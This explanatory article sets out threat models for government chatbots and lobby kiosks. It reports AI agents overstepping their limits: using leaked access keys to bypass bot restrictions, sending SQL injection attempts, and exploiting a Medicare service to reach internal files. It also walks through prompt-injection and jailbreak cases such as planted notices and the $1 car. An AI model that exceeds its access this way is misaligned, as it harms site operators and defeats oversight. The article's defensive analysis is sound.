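# Security threat models for public-sector conversational kiosks and chatbots

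## What are public-sector chatbots and kiosks, and why can their users misdirect them?

A public-sector chatbot is a program that answers the public's questions in ordinary language on behalf of a government body. It may run on a council's website, in a government app or on a kiosk, a terminal in a town hall, airport or community centre where visitors type or speak their questions. Older chatbots pick their replies from a prepared list. Newer ones use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces a reply by continuing the text it is given. Language models make these services far more flexible, but they also give users a way to redirect the chatbot, because the model receives the operator's instructions and the user's words through the same channel.

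### One question, from microphone to screen

The example kiosk is a hypothetical terminal in a council's town hall. It has a touch screen, a microphone, a scanner and a printer. It answers questions using information from the council's website and looks up appointments. A visitor asks it what to bring to register a marriage.

Speech-recognition software turns the question into text, which ordinary code can check before any model processes it. The kiosk's software then fetches the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, such as to answer only from council guidance and give no legal advice. In the retrieval step, the software searches an index of the council's pages for passages close in meaning to the question and finds the registrar's page and a list of fees. It joins the system prompt, those passages, the conversation so far and the new question into one text and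 sends it to the model, which returns a draft. If the draft passes an output check, the kiosk displays it and offers a printed checklist. The input and output checks are guardrails, which run outside the main model call and pass, flag or block text.

DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, is one of the fuller public descriptions of a working pipeline. It describes the government chatbot of the same name. Pattern-matching code rejects any question containing something that looks like an email address, phone number or card number. A language model sorts the remaining questions into categories, which determine how the system responds. The system searches roughly 700,000 passages of guidance, the model writes an answer from the results, and another model call screens the answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice. The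 user then gets the answer with links to the source pages. Because the sorting and screening calls also process text that the user has influenced, they may share any weakness the main call has.

### What a kiosk adds

Someone who uses a government assistant on their own phone has often already proved their identity. Users of Diia.AI, the assistant on Ukraine's national services portal, must log in before they can type anything, according to UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*. A lobby terminal usually has no login, so the operator has no account to suspend after abuse and cannot tell whether the person asking about an appointment is the person who booked it. The City of Raleigh, North Carolina, avoided the identity problem by limiting what its terminal could reveal. "Daisy", an avatar in a community-centre lobby, cannot access anything behind a login, take payments or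 enrol anyone, according to City of Raleigh's *Daisy*.

Visitors also share the device. Unless the software clears the conversation after each session, it remains when the next visitor arrives, including any odd instructions the previous visitor gave.

Kiosk hardware adds further risks. El Paso County in Texas runs kiosks that print forms and connect residents to staff by live video, Kiosk Marketplace reports. A misdirected program might operate any attached device, and people can also tamper with the casing and ports by hand. Advanced Kiosks' *Practical AI Self Service for Public‑Facing Environments*, a vendor's page and so not a neutral source, acknowledges that public buildings are "noisy, diverse, and unpredictable". A microphone there picks up whoever is nearest or loudest, and a whole queue can witness a rude answer that only one person would see on a phone. In Raleigh, City of Raleigh's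 *Meet Daisy* notes, staff are close by. They can see someone misbehaving at a screen, which a website operator cannot do.

### Four capability levels

How much any of this matters depends on what the service is able to do.

**Level 1 chatbots give scripted replies.** If a question contains certain keywords, the program selects a matching answer from a fixed set. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* notes that some North Carolina cities and counties have used such chatbots for years, and that they cannot make up new information. Users therefore cannot get a reply that the local government did not write, however they phrase a question. Dated announcements of individual scripted services are hard to find, perhaps because governments no longer issue press releases about them, so the best recent evidence is about these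 chatbots in general. *내년부터 세금·돌봄도 AI 상담…‘AI 정부’ 뭐가 달라지나* (강, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an official at South Korea's interior ministry contrasted existing chatbots, which return set answers from rules coded by experts, with an integrated AI service due at the end of 2027.

**Level 2** services answer from published guidance. A language model words the reply, and retrieval supplies the facts. In April 2026, the City of Miami launched one on its website for questions about code compliance. It draws on city and municipal-code sources and works in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole (City of Miami, 2026). A user who misdirects a level 2 service can make it display text that embarrasses the city or misleads a resident, but can't make it change a record.

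**Level 3** services read scans, photographs or web pages that the operator did not write. 동아일보's *AI가 행정 서류 읽어주고 고독사 예방* (2026) describes a handheld device that the Yongsan district office in Seoul installed in May 2026 to read aloud, summarise and translate paper documents for people with poor sight. The article does not identify the kind of model inside. This level matters for security because the document's author, a third party, contributes text to the system without touching it.

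**Level 4: reading or changing personal records.** Chatbots at this level can act on a user's message. Since May 2026, Diia.AI users have been able to obtain residence certificates and pay fines inside the chat, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). South Korea's "AI secretary", on trial since March 2026, issues about 100 kinds of official document and books about 1,200 kinds of public facility in response to chat messages, according to 서울신문's *“대출 서류 떼줘” 한마디면 AI국민비서가 알아서 척척* (2026). Apolitical's *TAMM* repeats the Abu Dhabi government's claim that more than 1.9 million service cases have been completed through conversational AI.

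The example kiosk spans three levels of the scheme, with its website answers at level 2, its scanner at level 3 and its appointment lookup at level 4. It makes sense to rate a service by its most powerful function, and to rate it again whenever it gains a function, because services tend to move up the levels. South Korea's AI Government24 had 28.48 million cumulative users in a pilot of about three months, and the ministry plans to let it issue documents on spoken request around the end of 2026, according to 최 (2026), in *“등본 줘” 말 한마디면 끝…대화만으로 민원 해결하는 'AI 에이전트' 도입*.

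### Where language-model terminals stand today

Most of the well-documented services are websites and apps. There are also terminals in public buildings, but information about them comes mainly from short notices about trials, which seldom identify the model. One exception is "Laura", an avatar that Sunshine Coast Council in Queensland trialled at its municipal centre. iTnews' *Sunshine Coast Council trains AI kiosk for in-person help* reports that it uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Other terminals have to be judged by their behaviour. One that accepts open-ended questions in several languages probably uses a language model, but the label "AI" in a press notice is not enough to show that it does.

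In Tokyo, Toshima Ward put an AI avatar on its ground-floor information desk in June 2026, also as a trial. When the avatar cannot resolve a query, a human operator at a remote site takes over, according to the ward's newsletter, 広報としま (2026). South Korea has several similar terminals:

- Miryang City Hall tested an avatar kiosk from 10 March to the end of April 2026 and made the same service available through a QR code, so anybody could try things out on it from home (도 (2026), in *밀양, ‘AI 아바타’가 24시간 민원 처리*, has the details).
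- Siheung opened one in June in a neighbourhood where 26,693 registered foreign residents live. It holds spoken conversations in five languages, as 박, in *시흥시, AI 다국어 민원 안내 키오스크 서비스 개시*, reports.
- Gangnam's district office has a hologram guide in its lobby that answers from two public websites. The district intends to add its internal guidelines for handling civil requests, SBS's *"오사랑입니다" 강남구청 로비에 뜬 '만능 직원' 정체* adds, which would put staff material within reach of a lobby conversation.

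American airports have also taken up the idea. Miami International has four holograms that give directions with the help of an AI chatbot and a mapping platform (Phelps, 2026, *Holographic humans are helping travelers find their way at airports*). LaGuardia's Terminal B, which is run by the terminal-management company LaGuardia Gateway Partners, has one called Bridget (Mitchell, 2026, *LaGuardia Terminal B unveils AI hologram for travellers*). San José is testing a humanoid robot that speaks more than 50 languages (AviationPros, *San José airport launches AI-powered humanoid robot to assist passengers*).

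A kiosk's appearance does not reliably show whether it uses a chatbot. The hologram pods that Abu Dhabi announced in October 2025 connect visitors to a live human agent (Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement, 2025), while the emirate's language technology is in its app. Even less public information is available about railway stations and museums, but that does not mean they have no conversational terminals.

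### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Security engineers have faced a similar problem with databases, which programs often query in a language called SQL. If a web form asks for a surname and careless code pastes the visitor's input directly into an SQL command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does, and in bad cases can read or alter the entire database. This is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database treats that input only as a surname to look up, never as part of the command, so a fragment of SQL typed into the form matches nobody.

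A language model has no such gap. Software splits the joined text (system prompt, passages, question) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model calculates which token is likely to come next given all the earlier ones. Developers insert markers to show where the operator's text stops and the visitor's begins, and model makers train models to give the operator's part more weight. These measures make a stray instruction less likely to steer the reply, but they don't rule it out, because the markers are also tokens in the same text.

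Chatbots also differ from web forms in what users may legitimately send. Nobody filling in a surname field has a legitimate reason to send SQL, but kiosk visitors regularly ask the model to shorten an answer, explain it more simply or say it in Vietnamese, and the operator wants it to comply. A rule against following any user instruction would therefore break the service. The model has to distinguish welcome instructions from unwelcome ones, and it does so through the same fallible prediction that produces the rest of its output.

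The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison had become dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a cure. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so a fix has no existing boundary to enforce. Filters for known attack phrases also fail, because an attacker can reword a phrase without limit.

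David C's alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. If the confusion is permanent, the designer should limit what the deputy can do. David C reasons that when a model has access to tools, the operator should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. A service that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

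The claim that no equivalent fix exists is an argument from how current models work, not a proof. David C accordingly says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate the problem. His premise holds for a council buying a chatbot now, but a future design that carried data in a separate channel would weaken it for scanned letters and web pages. That design would help much less with the visitor's own words, which the service has to treat as instructions to be useful.

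### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is *direct* when the user supplies the text. For example, a visitor tells the council's chatbot to talk like a pirate, and the chatbot gives the bin-collection times in pirate talk.

Prompt injection is *indirect* when the text arrives in a document, page or record. For example, a gardening club that may post its own notices on the council's events page adds a line asking any chatbot to mention its plant sale. A resident who asks about parking then hears about the plant sale, despite having done nothing unusual, and has no idea why.

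A *jailbreak* is an attempt to make a model produce content that its maker or operator has forbidden. A user of the example kiosk might coax it into writing a rude limerick about the mayor, even though its system prompt forbids jokes about named people.

The limerick is a jailbreak carried out through direct injection, a combination so common that people often use the two words interchangeably. The pirate is direct injection without a jailbreak, since nobody had forbidden pirate talk, though the operator never meant to offer it. The plant sale is indirect injection, and it isn't a jailbreak either. If a technician opens the bare model, with no system prompt or documents, and gets it to break its maker's content rules, that is a jailbreak without injection, because there are no operator's instructions to displace.

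Definitions of jailbreaking vary, which matters when comparing test results. The pirate example would count as jailbreaking under DSIT's definition, getting output "outside its intended use", but not under the UNC School of Government's, which ties the word to a chatbot's content restrictions.

All three terms exclude a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. The UNC School of Government recounts that New York City's chatbot once confirmed, without being tricked, that an employer may fire a worker for complaining of sexual harassment, which is illegal. A false statement extracted by a prankster can be word for word the same as one produced by an honest question. To tell them apart, the operator has to look at what the person typed and work out what they were trying to do.

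## Who misuses them, and what do they want?

An operator that knows what somebody wants can often guess what they will try next. A prankster stops once the chatbot has sworn, while a thief keeps going until it produces money or data. A public body can expect visitors of roughly these kinds:

| Who | Motive | Skill | Access | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious testers | Seeing what the chatbot will do | Low | Website or kiosk | Odd answers, a few wasted model calls |
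| Pranksters | A laugh, or a screenshot to share | Low, often copied from others | Website or kiosk | A rude or absurd reply under an official logo |
| People after a free general-purpose chatbot | Essays or computer code without paying | Low by hand, moderate if they automate it | Mostly websites | Higher bills, slower service |
| Campaigners and journalists | Evidence that the service is unreliable or biased | Moderate, with patience | Mostly websites | Loss of public trust, sometimes deserved |
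| Fraudsters | Money, accounts, personal details | Moderate | Services that hold records | Theft, false official advice |
| Organised attackers | Bulk data, disruption, a way into the network | High | Anything connected, including staff logins | Data breach, outage |
| AI agents | Finishing a task that somebody set | High but uneven | Anything online | Floods of requests, probing for weaknesses |

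Public figures on how common each kind is are scarce, although DSIT has measured the rate of jailbreak attempts on GOV.UK Chat.

### What there is to lose

People act on what a government tells them. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the second International AI Safety Report (February 2026) noted that users tend to follow incorrect automated advice because they miss the signs of error or trust the system over their own judgement. A council's logo above the answer presumably adds to that trust, so the authority of an official answer is worth protecting even in a level 2 service that holds no secrets.

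Personal data is most obviously at risk at level 4, where the chatbot reads records. But residents also tell a level 2 chatbot about debts, illnesses and divorces to get a useful answer, and its conversation logs may keep what they typed.

Operators commonly pay for a hosted model by the token, so a visitor who has the chatbot write a long program costs far more than one who asks about bin collections. An operator can cap its daily spending, but then the chatbot stops answering residents once strangers have used up the day's budget.

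The network behind the service may be worth more to an attacker than the chatbot itself. Two security researchers examined Olivia, a chatbot that McDonald's used in hiring. After prompt injection failed, they noticed a login link for staff of the supplier, Paradox.ai, and tried common usernames and passwords. They gained full access to the application data in 30 minutes, according to AI Magazine (2025). Even a perfect safeguard on the model would not have stopped them, because they got in through the staff login.

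### Mistakes that nobody provoked

Some of the most embarrassing failures involve no misuse. New York City announced its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 as a way for business owners to learn about city rules. Five months later, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that, according to the chatbot, employers could take workers' tips and landlords could discriminate by source of income. The chatbot also gave the wrong minimum wage and indicated that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Filters for prompt injection don't prevent such errors, because an ordinary question about tips can produce them.

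The city left the chatbot online, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot*. Officials added a warning against treating its answers as legal or professional advice, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would take. Eventually visitors had to accept its limitations before they could ask anything.

In January 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's AI chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), and City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone.

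The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, found similar errors early in 2026. It put more than 22,000 typical citizen questions, such as how to apply for universal credit, to general-purpose language models and compared the replies with official sources. Many replies were correct, but quality varied a lot, especially on specialised or less common questions, and replies rarely indicated that the model lacked the answer. One reply, from Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, according to Computer Weekly. A parent who believed this could pay for an unnecessary court case.

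The ODI did not test a government service, and Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so its errors are weak evidence of how often a chatbot bought today would be wrong. Retrieval from official pages should help, but UNC School of Government warns that the answers will repeat whatever is outdated or contradictory on the council's website. The more useful finding for an operator is that the models failed to indicate when they lacked an answer, so it can't rely on a chatbot to flag its own mistakes.

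### Deliberate misuse

Bad publicity attracts people who want to test a chatbot. After the first MyCity story, readers asked the chatbot their own questions about work and housing, according to THE CITY (2024). The Markup describes some of these questions as farcical. In one answer, UNC School of Government notes, the chatbot said a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites in it. The person who asked was probably not a restaurateur, but the answer was still wrong. An operator that dismisses all such conversations as mischief will miss faults that also affect ordinary residents.

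Pranksters try to get a chatbot to say something it otherwise wouldn't. In December 2023, Chris Bakke got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a car for $1. The following month, a customer of the parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and write a poem mocking the company. DPD then switched off the AI part of the service.

A penetration tester (someone organisations pay to attack their systems) writes in TechTarget that the Chevrolet episode was unimpressive at first, since the dealer would never honour the offer and the damage stayed within one chat session, but that their opinion has since "changed dramatically". The tester's original view still seems about right for a level 2 chatbot, but not for one that can change records.

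Some people just want a chatbot that somebody else pays for. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) describes a project on the code-sharing site GitHub that modifies a free coding tool to use the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot as its default model. The project's developers were also looking at Home Depot, IKEA and other brands. A government chatbot without a login would suit such a tool just as well. Kiosks are less exposed because each serves one visitor at a time and is an inconvenient place to write software.

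Campaigners and journalists are harder to classify. The New York reporters served the public by exposing real errors. A campaigner might instead spend an hour coaxing a chatbot into insulting a minister and publish only its final reply. The operator should correct real errors and explain how a coaxed insult came about, and it needs the whole conversation to do either.

Fraudsters have little use for a level 2 chatbot, except as a source of official-looking text. A screenshot in which the council seems to approve a grant could help them sell a bogus application service. A chatbot that can change accounts is much more useful to them, as the thefts of Instagram accounts showed.

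### AI agents as visitors

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal through many steps, such as opening web pages and running code. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used government websites in ways the company had not intended. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that most of the agents were doing routine research and that models often turn to government sites as authoritative sources (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*). OpenAI has alerted "dozens" of institutions around the world, according to *OpenAI bots meddled with multiple US government agency sites* (Hays and Jamali, 2026).

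The incidents vary widely in seriousness. At the US Securities and Exchange Commission, agents read public information, and OpenAI found no evidence that they used the agency's credentials or accessed anything private, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that other agents found access keys that people had carelessly left online and used them to pull data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The statistics were public, but the agents had bypassed restrictions meant to keep bots out. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* sensibly distinguishes both kinds of incident from attempts to exploit a security weakness, which also happened.

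On 17 June 2026 agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department site that publishes civil rights data about schools. The activity included a crude SQL injection attempt, which failed. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) matched the requests to a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states, taken from a public benchmark for web research. This suggests that nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which points to OpenAI, though the company was still investigating in late September. The researchers found similar probing at Library and Archives Canada, where 13 of 899 requests carried attack code, but they do not confidently attribute it to OpenAI. They found no case in their data of an agent reaching non-public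 information.

In June, an OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the normal route failed, the agent found a vulnerability in the Medicare statistics service and reached internal files, but no patient records, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. OpenAI did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September. The company acknowledges the unauthorised access and apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

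All these cases concern websites and data services, so the threat to chatbots is an inference. It seems a fair one, because a chatbot that answers from official guidance is the sort of source a research agent looks for. If each reply cost one cent, an agent run on the scale of the Education Department case, made to answer a benchmark question, would cost the chatbot's operator $2,000. An agent of this kind can't use a physical kiosk, but it can reach a web version like the one Miryang offered through a QR code.

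Agents also make it harder to infer intent from a log. Security staff who see an SQL injection attempt normally assume malice. In the Education Department case, the purpose was apparently to look up school statistics. The operator has to block the request either way, but it would be wrong to conclude that a criminal had singled out the service.

### Fabricated misuse

In spring 2026, a story spread that McDonald's support chatbot would do free coding work for customers, with screenshots of it offering McNuggets afterwards. The magazine Fast Company looked into the story that April and reported that McDonald's had investigated internally and found no evidence that it happened. The screenshots and videos were probably fake. A similar image of Chipotle's chatbot from a month earlier was definitely Photoshopped, according to V8 Global's *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake*, a blog post that retells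 Fast Company's findings.

Although the story has been corrected, Pignati (2026) still presents it as fact and draws lessons from it in *McDonald's Chatbot*, an article on a security vendor's website with an update date of October 2026. The Chipotle case is less clear. According to the GitHub project that Downes describes, the chatbot really did write code and was still live in June. The fake picture does not rule out that the chatbot could do what it shows, but the project's claim is weak evidence that it could, because it comes from people promoting a joke.

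A council could easily face the same problem. Anybody can fake an image of the town-hall chatbot insulting an ethnic minority, and local reporters will want a response that afternoon. "We don't think it would say that" is a poor answer, particularly if the chatbot has said strange things before. The council needs to look up what its chatbot actually displayed.

Checking a screenshot against the log reliably exposes a fake only if the log is complete. If the log holds every reply with its time, and the reply in the screenshot isn't there, the screenshot is very probably fake. A log that keeps one conversation in ten can confirm that a reply was real but can hardly ever show that one was invented. How long the operator keeps the log also matters, because a screenshot may surface after the operator has deleted the conversation, which privacy rules may require.

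### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and its limits

Discussions of who pays for a chatbot's mistake often cite a Canadian small claim. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the reply, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

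Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to prove five things:

- the other side owed them a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- the claimant reasonably relied on it;
- the reliance caused a loss.

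Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid CA$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost CA$979.48 at the bereavement rate, and received the difference of CA$650.88, plus interest and fees.

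The decision carries limited weight. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners LLP. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. *A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, says it is unclear whether the chatbot even used AI.

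Moffatt had also asked a sincere question. Someone who has manipulated a chatbot into offering a car for $1 knows that the dealer made no such offer, and would struggle to show that they reasonably relied on it. The tribunal did not have to consider that situation, so this is an inference from its test. Indirect injection would be harder to judge. A resident who got a false answer because a third party had planted text on a web page would have relied on it as innocently as Moffatt did, and the outcome would probably depend on whether the operator had taken reasonable care to prevent it.

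Rivers based the duty of care on the "commercial relationship" between a service provider and a consumer, which may not exist when a council explains for free how to register a marriage. The UNC School of Government reports that North Carolina's courts have not yet decided whether a local government is liable for its chatbot's errors. Liability there would depend on the type of claim, whether the government had waived its immunity by buying insurance, and whether running a chatbot counts as a governmental function.

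The value of disclaimers is also unsettled. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether suitable wording would have protected it. The UNC School of Government suggests that local governments consider a clear warning, but asks what use a chatbot is if residents must verify every answer with an official.

Kevin D. Kim, New York's commissioner for small business services, cited the Air Canada case when discussing MyCity. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup (2024), and he worried about losing the public's trust. A government can also run into trouble without being sued. In a hypothetical from the UNC School of Government, a resident asks the city's chatbot whether a small second home in her backyard needs a permit, gets the wrong answer and builds it. When the city tries to enforce its code, she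 produces a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

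## How is a threat model built for such a service?

A threat model is a structured account of what an operator wants to protect, from whom, by which routes somebody could attack it, and what the operator does about each. For a council chatbot it can be one diagram and a few pages of tables. Building one usually takes six steps:

1. Draw the data flows: what information enters the system, where it goes and where it ends up.
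2. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted to a more trusted part of the system and needs a check.
3. List the threats at each boundary.
4. Rank the threats by likelihood and harm.
5. Assign a measure and an owner to each threat that needs one.
6. Record which risks the operator accepts, and who accepted them.

People often use "threat" and "risk" interchangeably, which makes the ranking harder. Oras (2025), in *Threat-Based Analysis and Management of Security Risks in AI Chatbot Systems*, separates the terms. An asset is anything valuable that helps an organisation reach its goals. A threat involves someone with a method of attacking an asset, and a risk arises when the threat exploits a vulnerability and harms the asset. A control is a means of treating the risk.

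At the example kiosk, the appointment list is an asset. The threat is a man who wants to know when his ex-wife will be in the building. A lookup that needs only her surname and date of birth, both of which he knows, is a vulnerability. Asking for a code from the confirmation letter is a control, which makes the risk much smaller but leaves the threat unchanged.

### Drawing the data flows

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) lists four things to identify: the processes that handle data, the stores that keep it, the flows between them, and the external entities that interact with the system. The kiosk's external entities are its visitors, the people who wrote any documents they scan, the clubs that post on the council's events page, the company that hosts the language model, and the kiosk supplier's engineers. Its data stores are the search index, the appointments database,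 the current session's memory, and the conversation log.

In a first design, before anyone has added security measures, data might move like this:

- The visitor's typed or spoken words go to the kiosk software, which adds them to the session's memory.
- The scanner turns a page into an image, and text-recognition software adds the words on it to the conversation.
- Every night, a program copies the council's web pages into the search index, which supplies passages for each answer.
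- The kiosk software sends the system prompt, passages, scanned text and conversation to the hosted model. The model returns either a draft answer or a request to look up an appointment.
- The lookup program takes a surname and date of birth from that request, searches the appointments database and gives the matching record to the model, which words the reply.
- The reply goes through an output check to the screen and, if the visitor wants a copy, to the printer.
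- The kiosk software copies the conversation to a log that council staff and the supplier can read.
- The supplier's engineers log in remotely to update the terminal.

The engineers' login belongs in the diagram, though it is easy to leave out because visitors never see it. After prompt injection failed, the two researchers got into McDonald's hiring system through a supplier's staff login.

### Marking the trust boundaries

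Data crosses an obvious trust boundary when a visitor types or speaks. Scanned documents need a separate boundary, because an honest visitor may scan a letter written by someone dishonest. The nightly copy of the website also needs one, because although the council trusts its own pages, anyone allowed to post on the events page can add text to the index.

The boundary between the model and the appointments database matters most. A visitor's words influence everything the model produces, so the council has no reason to trust the model's lookup requests more than it trusts the visitor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute NIST's guide NIST AI 100-2, recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing the application around that. At the kiosk, ordinary code outside the model should decide whether a visitor may see a particular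 record, because a system prompt telling the model to be careful with records does not enforce that decision.

Text sent to the hosted model crosses another boundary when it leaves the council's control. A company may then store a resident's question about debt on its servers for as long as the contract allows.

A shared terminal also has a boundary between one visitor and the next, although nothing on a diagram of wires and servers shows it.

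The casing is a physical boundary. Behind it are ports, cables and an operating system, and probably a connection to the council's network.

### Listing threats with STRIDE

Staff could now sit round a table and suggest what might go wrong at each boundary. Microsoft used to teach its own engineers to brainstorm in this way, and found that it "works a lot better with some structure". The structure it settled on is STRIDE, which Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder developed at the company, according to Wikipedia's *STRIDE (security)*. Each letter stands for a class of threat. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* pairs each class with a kind of control:

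| Threat class | Meaning | Matching control | Example at the kiosk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A visitor looks up a neighbour's appointment |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity | A club's notice plants an instruction in the search index |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | Tying actions to users | A visitor who coaxed out an insult claims to have asked about parking |
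| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | A visitor reads the previous visitor's conversation |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability | Somebody uses up the day's budget for model calls |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Authorisation | A visitor gets out of the kiosk application and into the operating system |

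Going through the six STRIDE classes at every boundary takes an afternoon and turns up threats that nobody would have thought of unprompted. The classes are only prompts, so someone still has to work out, for example, what tampering would mean for a scanned letter. Microsoft therefore overstates the method in its 2012 article when it claims that STRIDE determines the list of threats "automatically".

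Two of the controls, non-repudiation and authentication, fit a lobby terminal badly. The kiosk has no login, so it can't tie actions to users. It can still keep a record of what happened, and Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a summary of the method for students, treats repudiation as mainly a matter of what evidence the system's designer has. A complete log would show what the visitor typed, even if the council never learns who the visitor was. The definition of authentication in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* allows for operators who are "willing to accept anonymous users", so the council can accept them for questions about bin collections and refuse them for appointments.

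STRIDE has no category for errors that no attacker caused, so a team that relied on it alone would miss the kind of failure that made New York's chatbot notorious. It also spreads prompt injection over several categories. The same injection counts as information disclosure if the model then reveals a record, and as elevation of privilege if it gives the visitor access to a function meant for staff. STRIDE also doesn't rank the threats it identifies.

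### Adding what is specific to language models

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit organisation, keeps a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on large language models. For the edition of August 2026, OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of experts and thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

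1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency (more functions, permissions or freedom to act than the job needs)
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from, or the model itself)
6. unbounded consumption (no limit on how much the model is used)
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure (leaks of text that users aren't meant to see, such as the system prompt)
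9. vector and embedding weaknesses (faults in the kind of index that retrieval searches)
10. improper output handling (passing the model's output to other software without checking it)

The list fills two gaps in STRIDE. It includes misinformation, which can happen without an attacker, and it treats prompt injection as a separate problem.

A council shouldn't copy the order, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not be in the top ten if risks were ranked only by the number of recorded incidents. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but the count would also be low if most injections did little damage. Misinformation is among the most frequent risks in the incident data, and it probably belongs at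 the top for a level 2 chatbot, which only answers from published guidance.

The experts' views match the incident data much more closely on sensitive information disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and on excessive agency, according to Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity in OWASP's announcement. Both risks depend on which data and systems the chatbot can access, which is a reason to worry more about the kiosk's appointment lookup than about its casual conversation.

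Vassilev and colleagues are more useful for thinking about attackers. They sort attacks by goal, which may be to make the service unavailable, make it perform wrongly, extract private information, or get round restrictions on what it may produce. They also sort attacks by what the attacker controls. An attacker with *query access* can send the model questions, and one with *resource control* can change a document or web page that the model will read. *Training data control* and *model control* mean being able to change the training data or the model itself. A council that rents a finished model can do little about either except choose its supplier carefully.

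Applied to the kiosk, this sorting separates people who would otherwise all be labelled "attackers". A prankster in the lobby has only query access. The gardening club has resource control and never needs to visit. A fraudster who mails a resident a fake letter, hoping she will scan it, also has resource control, and the resident unknowingly supplies the query.

NIST's guide, by Vassilev and colleagues, does not cover ordinary inaccuracy or recommend how much risk to accept, because acceptable risk depends on the application. It does help the council decide what counts as a secret. It cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The council should therefore write its system prompt as if residents will read it, and keep passwords and staff phone numbers out of it.

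MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) maps the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests using it to identify threats and to test a system's resilience. It suits a security team planning a test better than a council officer filling in a first table. Since it is organised around adversaries, it presumably helps little with honest mistakes. The new OWASP list includes mappings to ATLAS, so an operator can start with the ten risks and look up only the techniques relevant to them.

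NCSC-IE's assessment starts with a public body's assets, which it sorts into six groups: data, identity and access management, IT infrastructure, AI agents, operational processes and vendors. It then follows an AI system from design to retirement, and lists the lack of a threat model first among the design-phase risks. The retirement phase deserves more attention than it usually gets because many lobby terminals are trials. When a trial ends, somebody has to delete the logs and scans, including the supplier's copies.

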